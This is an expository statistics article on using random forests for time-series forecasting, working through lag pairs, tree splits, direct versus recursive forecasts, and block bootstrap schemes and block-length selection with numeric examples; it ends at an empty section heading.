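# Random forests for time-series forecasting: block bootstrap samples, averaged trees and the limits of consistency theory for independent data

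## How a random forest is made into a forecaster

A random forest predicts one quantity from several others by growing many decision trees, each on a randomly altered version of the same data, and averaging their predictions. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, gave the method the form that most software still follows. He designed it for data in which the observations are independent, such as records of patients, houses or handwritten letters. Forecasters later applied it to inflation, energy demand and drug sales, where observations arrive in order and each tends to resemble the one before.

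The random forest algorithm does not use the time order of the observations. The forecaster has to account for that order when arranging the data, and may do so again when drawing the random samples used to grow the trees.

### From a series to pairs

Take eight consecutive values of a series:

1, 2, 3, 2, 0, −1, −2, 0

Suppose the forecaster wants to predict from the two latest values. At time $t$, these form the lag vector $X_t = (Y_t, Y_{t-1})$. Each row of training data pairs a lag vector with the outcome $h$ steps later, where $h$ is the horizon.

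| $t$ | Lag vector $(Y_t, Y_{t-1})$ | Outcome at horizon 1 | Outcome at horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | (0, 2) | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | (−2, −1) | 0 | (lies in the future) |

With two lags, eight values give six pairs at horizon 1 and five at horizon 2. In general, $T$ values, $p$ lags and a horizon of $h$ give $T - p - h + 1$ pairs, so a short series gives few pairs when $p$ or $h$ is large. The lag vector can also include other predictors, such as temperature in a forecast of drug sales.

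Neighbouring rows contain some of the same observations, unlike the rows in a table of patients. For example, the value 2 observed at time 4 is the horizon-1 outcome in the row for $t=3$, the first entry of the lag vector for $t=4$ and the second entry for $t=5$.

Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, a survey written for economists, put the forecasting problem in one line:

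$$Y_{t+h} = f_h(X_t) + U_{t+h}$$

Here $f_h$ is an unknown function, one for each horizon, and $U_{t+h}$ is an error with mean zero and finite variance. (Their lag vector starts at $Y_{t-1}$; this one starts at $Y_t$ to include the latest available value.) The usual target is the regression function $f_h(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+h} \mid X_t = x]$, the average outcome when the lag vector equals $x$. The forest estimates $f_h$ without assuming a formula for it.

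It helps to have a case in which the right answer is known. In the autoregression of order one with coefficient 0.8,

$$Y_t = 0.8\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

each value is four fifths of the last one plus a fresh random error $\varepsilon_t$, with mean zero and, say, variance 1. Then $f_1$ is 0.8 times the latest value and $f_2$ is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ times it. The second lag is useless once the first is in hand. The eight values above are a rounded stretch that such a series could easily produce, and since the last of them is 0, the correct forecast from that point is 0 at every horizon.

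### One tree, by hand

A regression tree divides the space of lag vectors into boxes and forecasts a constant in each. It starts with all the pairs in one box. Each cut uses one predictor and one threshold to separate the pairs whose value of that predictor is below the threshold from the rest. The algorithm tries every available cut and keeps the one that leaves the outcomes on each side closest to that side's average.

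Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, write the criterion out. For a cell $A$ holding $N(A)$ pairs, a predictor $j$ and a threshold $z$, the gain from the cut is

$$L(j,z) = \frac{1}{N(A)}\sum_{i \in A}(Y_i - \bar Y_A)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N(A)}\left[\sum_{i \in A_L}(Y_i - \bar Y_{A_L})^2 + \sum_{i \in A_R}(Y_i - \bar Y_{A_R})^2\right]$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome in pair $i$, $A_L$ and $A_R$ are the two new cells, and a bar marks the average outcome in a cell. This is the drop in variance that the cut achieves. The threshold always sits halfway between two neighbouring data points, which settles ties among thresholds that separate the pairs identically.

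At horizon 1 the six outcomes are 3, 2, 0, −1, −2 and 0. Their average is 0.33 and their squared deviations from it sum to 17.33. There are eight possible cuts, four on each lag. Cutting on $Y_t$ at 1 puts the outcomes −1, −2 and 0 on one side (average −1, squared deviations 2) and 3, 2 and 0 on the other (average 1.67, squared deviations 4.67). The total falls to 6.67, a gain of 1.78 per pair. Every other cut leaves a total of at least 12, so the tree uses this one.

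The algorithm also requires a rule for when to stop splitting. In his regression experiments, Breiman used "don't split if the node size is <5", where a node is a cell. Each new cell holds only three pairs, so the tree is finished. Its two final cells are called leaves, and its forecast in each leaf is the average outcome there, which is −1 when the latest value is below 1 and 1.67 when it is above. The lag vector at time 8 is (0, −2), which falls in the lower leaf, so the forecast for time 9 is −1.

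Under a laxer stopping rule, the upper leaf would split again. The best cut is on the older value, $Y_{t-1}$, at 2.5, and it reduces the squared deviations in that leaf from 4.67 to 0.5. In the autoregression, this apparent improvement would come purely from noise, because the older value has no bearing on the outcome. Deep trees routinely fit noise in this way, which is the main reason for growing more than one.

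Masini and colleagues note that a tree amounts to a linear regression on dummy variables, one per leaf, each equal to 1 when the lag vector falls in that leaf and 0 otherwise. Unlike in ordinary regression, the dummies are derived from the data. Every forecast is an average of outcomes in the training data, so a tree cannot forecast a value outside their range, which is a serious handicap for a series that keeps climbing to new highs.

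### From one tree to a forest

Breiman's forest adds two kinds of randomness. Before growing each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set from the pairs. The standard version uses the ordinary bootstrap, which draws one pair at a time, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some pairs then appear several times and others never. Subsampling instead draws fewer pairs than the data contain, without replacement. Both methods draw whole pairs, so every outcome stays with its own lag vector.

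Randomness also enters at each cut, where the algorithm picks a few predictors at random and searches for the best cut among those alone. Biau and Scornet list the defaults of randomForest, a widely used R package: 500 trees, about a third of the predictors drawn at each cut, and a minimum cell size of 5. The trees also differ from the regression trees of the 1980s in that they are not pruned after they have grown.

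A single draw from the table shows the effect. Suppose the bootstrap picks the horizon-1 pairs for $t$ = 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7, and suppose the random choice at the first cut leaves only the older lag $Y_{t-1}$ on offer. The best threshold is now 0. Below it lie the two copies of the pair for $t=7$, with an average outcome of 0; above it the average is 1.5. Both cells hold fewer than five pairs and growth stops. At time 8 the older lag is −2, so this tree forecasts 0 where the tree grown on the full table forecast −1. Averaging the two gives −0.5. A forest does the same over hundreds of trees:

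$$\hat f_h(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(x)$$

with $T_b(x)$ the forecast of tree $b$ at lag vector $x$ and $B$ the number of trees. How much the averaging helps depends on how far the trees err together.

That draw left out the pairs for $t=4$ and $t=6$. These are out-of-bag observations for that tree, so a forecaster can test the tree on them. Breiman found that each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the data, and he used the error on the out-of-bag observations in place of a separate test set.

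### Two steps ahead

Forecasts beyond the next value can be direct or repeated (also called recursive). A direct forecast comes from a model trained on the outcome $h$ steps ahead, here the last column of the table. A repeated forecast applies the one-step model several times, feeding its latest forecast back in each time as if it were data.

On the eight values, the two procedures give different forecasts for time 10. Repeating the one-step tree gives −1 for time 9. The lag vector then becomes (−1, 0), which falls in the same leaf, so the forecast for time 10 is also −1. A direct tree grown on the five horizon-2 pairs splits on the older lag at 1.5 and forecasts +1 for time 10. The correct value is 0. With so few pairs, neither error means much, but the two procedures estimate $f_2$ differently.

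When the true function is linear and known, recursive and direct forecasting give the same result. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of two lags. Substituting the one-step model $b_1 Y_t + b_2 Y_{t-1}$ into itself gives a two-step model with coefficients $b_1^2 + b_2$ and $b_1 b_2$. Every possible pair of two-step coefficients arises from some choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$, so repeating the one-step model doesn't exclude any linear two-step model on the same two lags. With $b_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = 0$, the two-step coefficients are 0.64 and 0.

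Curvature breaks the equivalence. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts*, derive the gap for two steps. With one lag and errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the true two-step average is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+2} \mid Y_t = x] \approx f(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f''(f(x)).$$

Applying the one-step forecast $f$ twice gives $f(f(x))$, which assumes that the next value will equal its forecast. The actual value will scatter around the forecast, and where $f$ is nonlinear, the effects of scatter above and below it do not cancel, so the result is biased. A direct model avoids this bias because its training data already contain the scatter.

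This is a respectable argument for direct forecasts, though it concerns only bias. In his contribution to the review *Forecasting* (2020), Souhaib Ben Taieb describes the practical record as mixed and the choice between direct and repeated forecasts as an empirical one. Green and colleagues dispute the textbook view that repetition always means more bias and less variance. They trained very small neural networks to forecast a standard benchmark series two steps ahead, using 50 random starts. Contrary to the textbook view, the repeated forecasts had lower average error and higher variance. This result is a warning against the rule of thumb more than a guide to forests, because they tested only neural networks and a forest's step-shaped function does not meet the smoothness conditions of their variance formula.

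Masini and colleagues build their survey on direct forecasts. In their framework a forecaster who wants the next twelve months trains twelve models.

### What it means for data to be dependent

In his treatment of regression, Breiman assumed that the training set is "independently drawn" from one distribution. Such observations are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and knowing one of them gives no information about the next. Pairs cut from a time series are not independent. Davis and Nielsen (2020), in *Modeling of time series using random forests*, point out that forecasters commonly ignore this in practice and treat the pairs like any other regression data, but that for the theory "things change dramatically".

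The other half, identical distribution, can still hold if the series is strictly stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of any set of its values stays the same when all the dates shift by the same amount. Masini and colleagues assume a weaker version, covariance stationarity, in which only the means, variances and covariances have to be stable over time. Even this excludes the random walk, which the autoregression becomes when its coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1. At 0.8 the series keeps returning to zero, and its variance settles at $1/(1 - 0.64) \approx 2.78$.

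Autocorrelation, the simplest measure of dependence, is the correlation between the series and itself $k$ steps earlier. In the example it equals $0.8^k$, which is 0.8 at one step, 0.33 at five and 0.11 at ten.

Correlation captures only linear association, and a tree can respond to any kind, so proofs about forests need a stronger notion. Goehry (2020), in *Random Forests for Time-Dependent Processes*, uses beta-mixing. Write $W_t$ for the pair at time $t$. The beta-mixing coefficient at gap $m$ is

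$$\beta_m = \sup_{l \ge 1}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\;\sup_{B}\;\bigl|\,P(B \mid W_1,\dots,W_l) - P(B)\,\bigr|\;\right]$$

where $B$ ranges over all events that depend only on $W_{l+m}, W_{l+m+1}$ and later pairs. To read it, start from the inside. Take some event in the future, at least $m$ steps away, and compare its probability given the whole past with its probability given nothing. Choose the event for which the difference is greatest, average that difference over possible pasts, and take the worst starting date $l$. The process is beta-mixing if $\beta_m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. For i.i.d. data it is zero at every gap from 1 upwards.

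How fast $\beta_m$ shrinks also matters. Goehry distinguishes algebraic mixing, where $\beta_m$ falls at least as fast as some power $m^{-r}$, from exponential mixing, where it falls at least as fast as $\exp(-b\,m^{k})$ for positive constants $b$ and $k$. With normally distributed errors, the autoregression with coefficient 0.8 mixes exponentially. If the series is at 3 today, its expected value ten steps ahead is only 0.32, against a long-run standard deviation of 1.67, so today's value has little influence by then. Goehry concedes that mixing rates are usually hard to estimate in practice.

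### The recipe and the state of its theory

In their survey, Masini and colleagues draw $B$ bootstrap samples from the original data and grow a tree on each, using a randomly selected subset of the predictors and requiring a minimum number of observations in every leaf. They then apply all the trees to the current lag vector and average the forecasts. Their method differs from Breiman's in the sampling. "Since we are dealing with time series," they write, "we use a block bootstrap", which means drawing runs of consecutive observations instead of single ones. They give no further reason, and for forests they specify neither a block length nor a way of forming the blocks. In their section on bagging, which averages models over bootstrap samples, they put each outcome and its predictors in one row of a matrix and draw blocks of rows. Applied to a forest, this would keep each outcome with its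 predictors.

*The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand* (2025), a comparison of forecasting models for Greece, gives a complete algorithm for a random forest with block bootstrap samples. The algorithm forms every run of $l$ consecutive pairs, draws enough runs with replacement to match the length of the series, joins them, trims any excess, and grows a tree with a random choice of predictors at each cut. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's GDP growth ahead of the official figures, mentions the block bootstrap but uses the ordinary one, on the grounds that it forecasts only one step ahead and the simpler method is more practical, and does not settle whether blocks would have been worth the extra work.

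The survey by Masini and colleagues gives two conflicting accounts of the theory of random forests. Directly after the recipe, they state that the theory exists only for i.i.d. data, and they cite proofs of consistency, meaning that the forest's estimate converges to the true regression function as the sample grows. In their later section on inference, they cite Davis and Nielsen, who proved consistency for a large class of forests on nonlinear autoregressions, series in which each value is a function of the last $p$ values plus a fresh error. Goehry's theorem for beta-mixing data had also appeared by then, so the first statement was too strong when they made it. It is more accurate as a description of where most of the work lies. Zhang, Lu and Zheng (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data*, still found the existing results "largely" confined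 to i.i.d. data and those for time series "quite limited".

Neither exception covers a forest grown on blocks. Davis and Nielsen's theorem is for trees grown on the full series, without resampling, and Goehry's is for a version of Breiman's forest that draws single pairs without replacement. Masini and colleagues treat the reason for drawing blocks as too obvious to argue. It comes from an older use of the bootstrap, which was to measure the uncertainty of an estimate rather than to forecast with trees.

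## Why dependent series are resampled in blocks

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to measure how much a statistic would vary from one sample to the next. To estimate the sampling error of an average of 400 observations, the bootstrap repeatedly draws 400 observations from the originals with replacement, averages each new sample, and takes the spread of those averages. This works well for independent data but can be badly wrong for an autocorrelated series, even for a mean, where the size of the error is easy to calculate.

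### The variance of a mean

Let $R(s)$ be the covariance between two values of a stationary series that lie $s$ steps apart, so that $R(0)$ is the variance. The variance of the average of $n$ values is the sum of the covariances between every value and every other, itself included, divided by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_i, Y_j)$$

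The double sum has $n$ terms with $i=j$, each equal to $R(0)$. For each gap $s$ it also has $2(n-s)$ terms equal to $R(s)$. Collecting them gives

$$n\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = R(0) + 2\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{s}{n}\right)R(s).$$

If the data are independent, every autocovariance except $R(0)$ is zero, so the variance of the mean is the variance of one observation divided by $n$.

When the errors in the earlier autoregression with coefficient 0.8 are scaled down to variance 0.36, the series has variance 1 and $R(s) = 0.8^s$. For $n = 400$, the right-hand side is 8.9, of which the variance contributes 1 and the covariances 7.9. The true standard error of the mean is therefore $\sqrt{8.9/400}$, or about 0.15.

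The ordinary bootstrap draws observations independently, so the covariances between draws are zero and the variance of a resampled mean is just the sample variance divided by $n$. Here that is about 1/400, which gives a standard error of 0.05, a third of the correct figure. Shuffling the 400 values beforehand would not change this estimate. Collecting more data does not help, because the true standard error and the bootstrap's estimate shrink at the same rate. A nominal 95% confidence interval built on 0.05 would contain the true mean only about half the time.

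Another way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise mean:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,R(0)}{R(0) + 2\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}(1-s/n)R(s)}$$

The effective sample size here is $400/8.9$, or about 45. For a long autoregression of order one with coefficient $\phi$, it is close to $n(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$. Negative autocorrelation increases it. At a coefficient of −0.4, high values tend to follow low ones and offset them in the average, so 200 observations give an average about as precise as one from 467 independent observations, and the ordinary bootstrap overstates the error.

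The effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated as well as on the series. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002), a review of the competing methods, gives the corresponding sum for the median, which uses the covariances of the signs of the deviations from the median. Signs are less strongly autocorrelated than the values, so with normal errors the same 400 observations are equivalent to about 63 independent ones for estimating a median, compared with 45 for a mean.

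### What blocks recover

When the bootstrap draws blocks of $l$ consecutive observations, each observation keeps its original neighbours within the block, and the dependence breaks only where two blocks meet.

For the mean, the effect is simple. A resampled mean is the average of $n/l$ independently drawn block means, and the variance of a block mean contains the covariances at gaps shorter than $l$. The bootstrap estimate is then approximately

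$$n\operatorname{Var}^*(\bar Y^*) \approx \hat R(0) + 2\sum_{s=1}^{l-1}\left(1-\frac{s}{l}\right)\hat R(s),$$

where the star marks resampled quantities and $\hat R(s)$ is the sample covariance at gap $s$. Compared with the true variance, the weight $1-s/n$ has become $1-s/l$. A block of 20 contains 19 pairs of neighbours and only 10 pairs that lie ten steps apart, so the sum keeps 95% of the covariance at gap 1 and half of it at gap 10. From gap 20 onwards it keeps nothing. At $l=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary bootstrap.

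In the example, blocks of 20 reduce the factor of 8.9 to about 7.0. The estimated standard error is 0.13, which is still too low but much closer to the true value than 0.05, and it implies an effective sample size of about 57. If every estimate were exactly 0.13, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean about 91% of the time.

### Four ways to cut the blocks

Carlstein (1986), in *The Use of Subseries Values for Estimating the Variance*, estimated the variance of a statistic by cutting a series into adjacent stretches, computing the statistic on each, and measuring how much the results varied. Resampling those stretches gives the non-overlapping block bootstrap. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, instead drew from all blocks of length $l$, including overlapping ones, which Bühlmann regards as the breakthrough. Liu and Singh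 had reached the same scheme independently in 1988, as Politis and Romano (1992) record in *A General Resampling Scheme for Triangular Arrays of Alpha-Mixing Random-Variables*. It is now usually called the moving block bootstrap.

Politis and Romano added two more schemes. The circular block bootstrap wraps the series so that the first value follows the last, then draws blocks of fixed length from the circle. The stationary bootstrap, from *The stationary bootstrap* (1994), also wraps the series but draws each block's length from a geometric distribution, $P(J=k) = p(1-p)^{k-1}$ with $p = 1/l$, so the average length is $l$.

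The eight values from the earlier example, 1, 2, 3, 2, 0, −1, −2, 0, show the differences at a block length of 3.

| Scheme | Blocks on offer | Ends of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | (1, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −1) | The last two values, −2 and 0, do not fill a block and drop out |
| Moving | Six blocks, from (1, 2, 3) to (−1, −2, 0) | The first and last values each lie in one block, the middle ones in three |
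| Circular | The same six, plus (−2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) | Every value lies in three blocks, but two blocks join the end to the beginning |
| Stationary | Any starting value, random length averaging 3 | Every value has the same chance of selection; blocks can run past the end |

With 400 observations and blocks of 20, there are 20 non-overlapping blocks, 381 moving blocks and 400 circular ones. Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Random Forests for Time Series*, note that moving blocks give little weight to the endpoints of the series, which can bias a resampled mean. Circular blocks correct this, but 19 of the 400 join the last observation to the first. In a stationary series this only adds to the many artificial joins between blocks, but in a series with a trend it could put the highest values directly before the lowest.

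The stationary bootstrap draws block lengths from a geometric distribution so that the resampled series is stationary given the data. With geometric lengths, a joint between blocks is equally likely after any observation, whereas fixed-length blocks put joints at regular intervals, which makes the series non-stationary. Geometric lengths vary widely. When the average is 20, one block in twenty is a single observation and nearly as many are longer than 60.

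The stationary bootstrap, which draws blocks of random length, estimates the variance of a mean about as precisely in large samples as the non-overlapping block bootstrap. Moving and circular blocks are the better choice for this task, because their variance estimates have two thirds of the variance of either method's at the same block length. This advantage over the stationary bootstrap is much smaller than people once thought. Lahiri, in *Theoretical comparisons of block bootstrap methods*, found that all four schemes have the same bias to a first approximation, but calculated that the stationary bootstrap's variance estimate has more than twice the variance of the non-overlapping one. A decade later, Nordman (2009), in *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance*, traced this difference to an apparent sign error in the proof and showed that the two have equal variance in large samples.

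### How long a block should be

Short blocks cut through dependence that they ought to preserve. Long blocks preserve it but leave few distinct stretches of data to draw from, so the estimate depends heavily on which stretches the series happened to contain. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, set out both effects for the mean. Define

$$g(0) = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} R(k), \qquad G = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} |k|\,R(k).$$

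The sum $g(0)$ is the value that $n\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)$ approaches in long series, and the sum $G$ gives extra weight to dependence at long gaps. For moving or circular blocks of length $l$, the bootstrap estimate has a bias of approximately $-G/l$ and a variance of approximately $\tfrac{4}{3}g(0)^2\,l/n$, so longer blocks reduce the bias but increase the variance.

In the running example, $g(0) = 9$ and $G = 40$. In the table below, the bias comes from the exact covariances and the random error comes from the large-sample formula, so the figures for the longest blocks are rough.

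| Block length | Average estimate (target 9) | Standard deviation of the estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Minimising the sum of squared bias and variance gives the best length:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{3\,G^2}{2\,g(0)^2}\right)^{1/3} n^{1/3}$$

For the example, this block length is 23. For the non-overlapping and stationary schemes, which have larger variance, it is 20. The curve is fairly flat near its minimum, so using 20 or 30 makes little difference here, but 5 is clearly too short.

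The best block length is proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data needs blocks only twice as long. A common shortcut sets $l = n^{1/3}$ and ignores the constant of proportionality. With 400 observations, this gives blocks of 7 and, in the example, a standard error of 0.11 instead of 0.15. The strength of the dependence affects the best length only through the constant, so the shortcut is reasonable only when the dependence is weak.

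The best block length also depends on what is being estimated. Hall, Horowitz and Jing (1995), in *On Blocking Rules for the Bootstrap with Dependent Data*, showed that it grows as $n^{1/3}$ for a bias or a variance, as $n^{1/4}$ for a one-sided distribution function and as $n^{1/5}$ for a two-sided one. All of these tasks concern the uncertainty of a statistic, and there is no reason to expect the same lengths to give the most accurate forecasts.

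Since $G$ and $g(0)$ are unknown in practice, Politis and White estimate them from the data:

1. Compute the sample autocorrelations and find the smallest lag $\hat m$ after which at least five in a row are negligible. Their suggested cutoff is $\pm 2\sqrt{\log_{10} n / n}$.
2. Estimate $G$ and $g(0)$ from the sample covariances, with full weight up to lag $\hat m$ and weights that fall in a straight line to zero at lag $2\hat m$.
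3. Put the estimates into the formula for $l_{\text{opt}}$.

With 400 observations the cutoff is 0.16. If the sample autocorrelations matched the true ones, they would fall below it after lag 8, and the rule would give a block length of 20, close to the optimum of 23. Patton, Politis and White (2009), in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, revised the constant for the stationary bootstrap after Nordman's discovery and reran the simulations. Across autoregressions with coefficients of 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4, the average selected length was between 86% and 114% of the optimal length. Individual selections varied much more. For moving or circular blocks with a coefficient of 0.1 and 200 observations, their standard deviation was 91% of the optimal length.

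The first step, choosing $\hat m$, is the one most sensitive to small changes in the rule. Politis and White give the example of a simulated series of 500 values, with a coefficient of 0.3, for which the rule picks $\hat m = 6$. Requiring six consecutive negligible autocorrelations instead of five changes $\hat m$ to 12, and widening the cutoff slightly changes it to 1. They advise looking at the autocorrelation plot and, in doubtful cases, preferring the small value.

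The rule is still in use, and *Simultaneous Inference for Nonlinear Time Series, a Sieve M-regression Approach* (2026) includes a version for several series at once. Hall and colleagues had proposed a more general alternative, which compares block lengths on shorter stretches of the series and scales the best one up to the full sample. *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (Nordman and Lahiri, 2014) studied how quickly this and another general selector approach the optimal block length. Practitioners have not settled on one method. *Bias-Corrected Machine-Learning Estimation of Chiral Condensate Cumulants* (2026), a study in particle physics, uses its own empirical rule because "no universally rigorous method has yet been established".

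One can also choose the block length by simulation. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) uses a related scheme, the block wild bootstrap, which leaves the residuals in place and multiplies all those in a block by the same random factor. When the true trend is a straight line, its test should falsely report acceleration 5% of the time. On simulated data with realistic autocorrelation, the test falsely reported acceleration 9.4 to 10.9% of the time with short blocks. Blocks of ten months reduced this to about 6%, and longer blocks barely improved on it, so a better block length would not have removed the remaining error.

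### When blocks work and when they fail

Kunsch proved that the block bootstrap is consistent, under suitable conditions, if the block length grows without limit but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the sample size. The series should be stationary, so that blocks from different periods are interchangeable, and its dependence should fade fast enough for the covariances to have a finite sum. Politis and White express this requirement on dependence through strong mixing, a weaker condition than beta-mixing, and a limit on how common extreme values can be. The statistic should also behave approximately like an average, as means, correlations and regression coefficients do in large samples.

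Block resampling can tolerate small departures from stationarity. *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays* shows that moving blocks and the stationary bootstrap still estimate the variance of a mean correctly when the variance of the observations changes over time. Trends and seasonal patterns are more serious problems and are usually removed first. Using 814 monthly values of the ozone layer's thickness above Arosa in Switzerland, Bühlmann removes the seasonal pattern, estimates the slow changes in level and variability, and draws blocks from what is left. The results supported a real decline in ozone with block lengths of 9 and 25, and also with a method that used no blocks.

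Long memory is a harder obstacle because the autocorrelations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. The variance of the mean then shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, and $g(0)$, the quantity that the block bootstrap estimates, does not exist. Bühlmann reports that blocks can still work for a mean whose distribution is normal in large samples, but only after a correction that depends on the rate of convergence, which is usually unknown. For some long-memory series, the mean has a non-normal limiting distribution. *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence* explains that block-bootstrapped means always approach a normal distribution, so they miss this limit however long the series is. The paper studies an alternative that computes the statistic on many short windows of the original data without joining them.

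Joints between blocks cause problems even in well-behaved series when the statistic depends on neighbouring values. Bühlmann's example is the correlation between each value and the next. Suppose an analyst cuts 512 observations into blocks of 8, joins 64 of them, and computes the correlation from the new series. At each of the 63 joints, the calculation pairs two values that did not follow one another in the original series. On a scatter plot, some of these points fall where the original data have none, and they can distort the estimate badly. Bühlmann's remedy is to form the pairs $(Y_{t-1}, Y_t)$ from the original series first and then draw blocks of pairs, so that the resample contains only pairs that occurred in the original.

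### Sieve and local bootstraps

The main advantage of block resampling is that it requires very few assumptions about how the series arose, but this generality makes it less accurate. With the best block length $l$, the typical error of the variance estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. Faster decay of the dependence does not improve this rate, because the weights $1-s/l$ reduce the covariances at every gap $s$, including the shortest.

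The autoregressive sieve bootstrap uses a model instead of blocks. It fits a linear autoregression, whose order may grow with the sample size, and generates a new series from the fitted equation and resampled residuals. When the series is linear and its dependence decays exponentially, the error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. Bühlmann compared the two methods on the median of 512 simulated observations. The sieve was clearly more accurate for a linear series, but it was biased for a nonlinear one, where the block bootstrap did better. In both cases, estimating the block length worked better than setting it to $n^{1/3} = 8$, with typical estimates of 22 for the linear series and 11 for the nonlinear one.

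For categorical data Bühlmann recommends a different sieve, a Markov chain whose memory length depends on the recent past. He tested it on 128 binary observations that recorded whether an autoregression with coefficient 0.8 was above zero. Nominal 90% intervals for the mean contained the true value in 71% of simulations with blocks and 74% with the sieve, a difference that means little with only 100 simulations. A second round of bootstrapping to correct the first raised the sieve's figure to 84%. Bühlmann does not consider this promising for blocks, because the first round has already broken the dependence where blocks join. The 71% shows that, despite the large-sample theory, even a block bootstrap with an estimated block length can produce intervals that contain the true value far less often than intended when the series is short and strongly dependent.

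His last comparison concerns a different kind of statistic, an estimate of the regression function $f_1$ with a single lag. The estimator, a kernel smoother, averages the outcomes that followed values close to $x$ and gives the closest ones the most weight. A local bootstrap keeps each lagged value in place and draws a new outcome for it from those that followed similar values. The draws are independent and use no blocks, yet the method is consistent for series with short-range dependence.

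In large samples, the error of a local smoother depends only on the distribution of the series at a single date and on the distribution of the next value given the current one. Observations near any particular value $x$ tend to lie far apart in time, so the dependence between them adds little to the error. In a finite sample this dependence still has some effect, and the local bootstrap cannot reproduce this effect.

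Bühlmann tested several block lengths on 512 values from a weakly dependent nonlinear series. When the random errors took only the values 1 and −1, blocks of 5 estimated the smoother's variance with about 40% lower mean squared error than the best local bootstrap, while blocks of 1, 3 and 8 showed no significant advantage. When the errors were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the most accurate block length was 1, which is the ordinary bootstrap applied to pairs.

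## What block resampling changes inside a forest

The usual argument for drawing blocks is that the ordinary bootstrap destroys the dependence between observations. Goehry and colleagues illustrate this with a month of hourly electricity use in a college laboratory. The original series has a regular daily pattern, which disappears when they draw single hours. Drawing blocks of 24 hours preserves most of it.

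The plots are correct, but they have no bearing on a forest, because growing a tree doesn't depend on the order of the training data, and reordering the data doesn't separate outcomes from their lags.

### A tree does not depend on the order of its rows

A tree places its cuts by comparing squared deviations and makes its forecasts by averaging outcomes. Both calculations are sums over pairs, and a sum is the same in any order. Apart from the handling of ties, a resample can therefore affect the tree only through the number of times each pair occurs in it. If $w_i$ is that number for pair $i$, the tree's forecast at lag vector $x$ is

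$$T(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A(x)} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in A(x)} w_i}$$

where $A(x)$ is the leaf that contains $x$ and $Y_i$ is the outcome in pair $i$. The cuts minimise squared deviations with the same weights, and a pair with weight 0 is out-of-bag.

The table below shows two resamples of the six horizon-1 pairs from the eight-value example. The ordinary draw is the same one as before, and the block draw joins the runs $t$ = 2 to 4 and $t$ = 3 to 5.

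| Pair | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | $t=5$ | $t=6$ | $t=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, ordinary draw | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight, two blocks of three | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since both draws take whole pairs, the relation between lags and outcomes, which is all the forest estimates, survives ordinary resampling.

Goehry and colleagues concede that flipping the order of the data after the bootstrap would not change the tree. In this sense, the algorithm treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution stays the same when observations swap places. But they argue that blocks make the data fit this treatment better. They give the example of an $m$-dependent series, in which observations more than $m$ steps apart are independent, and argue that blocks of length $m$ or more recover exchangeability.

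The ordinary bootstrap draws each row independently from the same list, so its rows are exchangeable given the original data, however dependent the series was. In a block resample only the blocks are exchangeable, because each row is drawn with its neighbours. Using blocks of length $m$ does not make the original data independent either. Rows inside a block are as dependent as before, and the last row of one block was next to the first row of the following block in the series. The idea of resampling in blocks comes from Goehry's proof for beta-mixing data, which divides the series into nearly independent blocks. The proof uses this division to analyse a forest that draws single rows.

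A better argument for blocks is that they make the trees vary more realistically. Ideally, each tree would be trained on a fresh series from the same distribution, and bootstrap samples are a substitute for those series. A fresh series would differ from the observed one in whole episodes, such as a longer cold spell or a milder recession, and blocks imitate that kind of difference. It does not follow that more realistic variation gives better forecasts. The block bootstrap also suits the way a forest stores its data. Bühlmann defines the method for statistics that do not depend on the order of the vectors they use, and warns that an analyst may have to redesign the computation to put a statistic in this form. A forest needs no redesign, because its training table already has one vector in each row.

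### Blocks of pairs and blocks of the raw series

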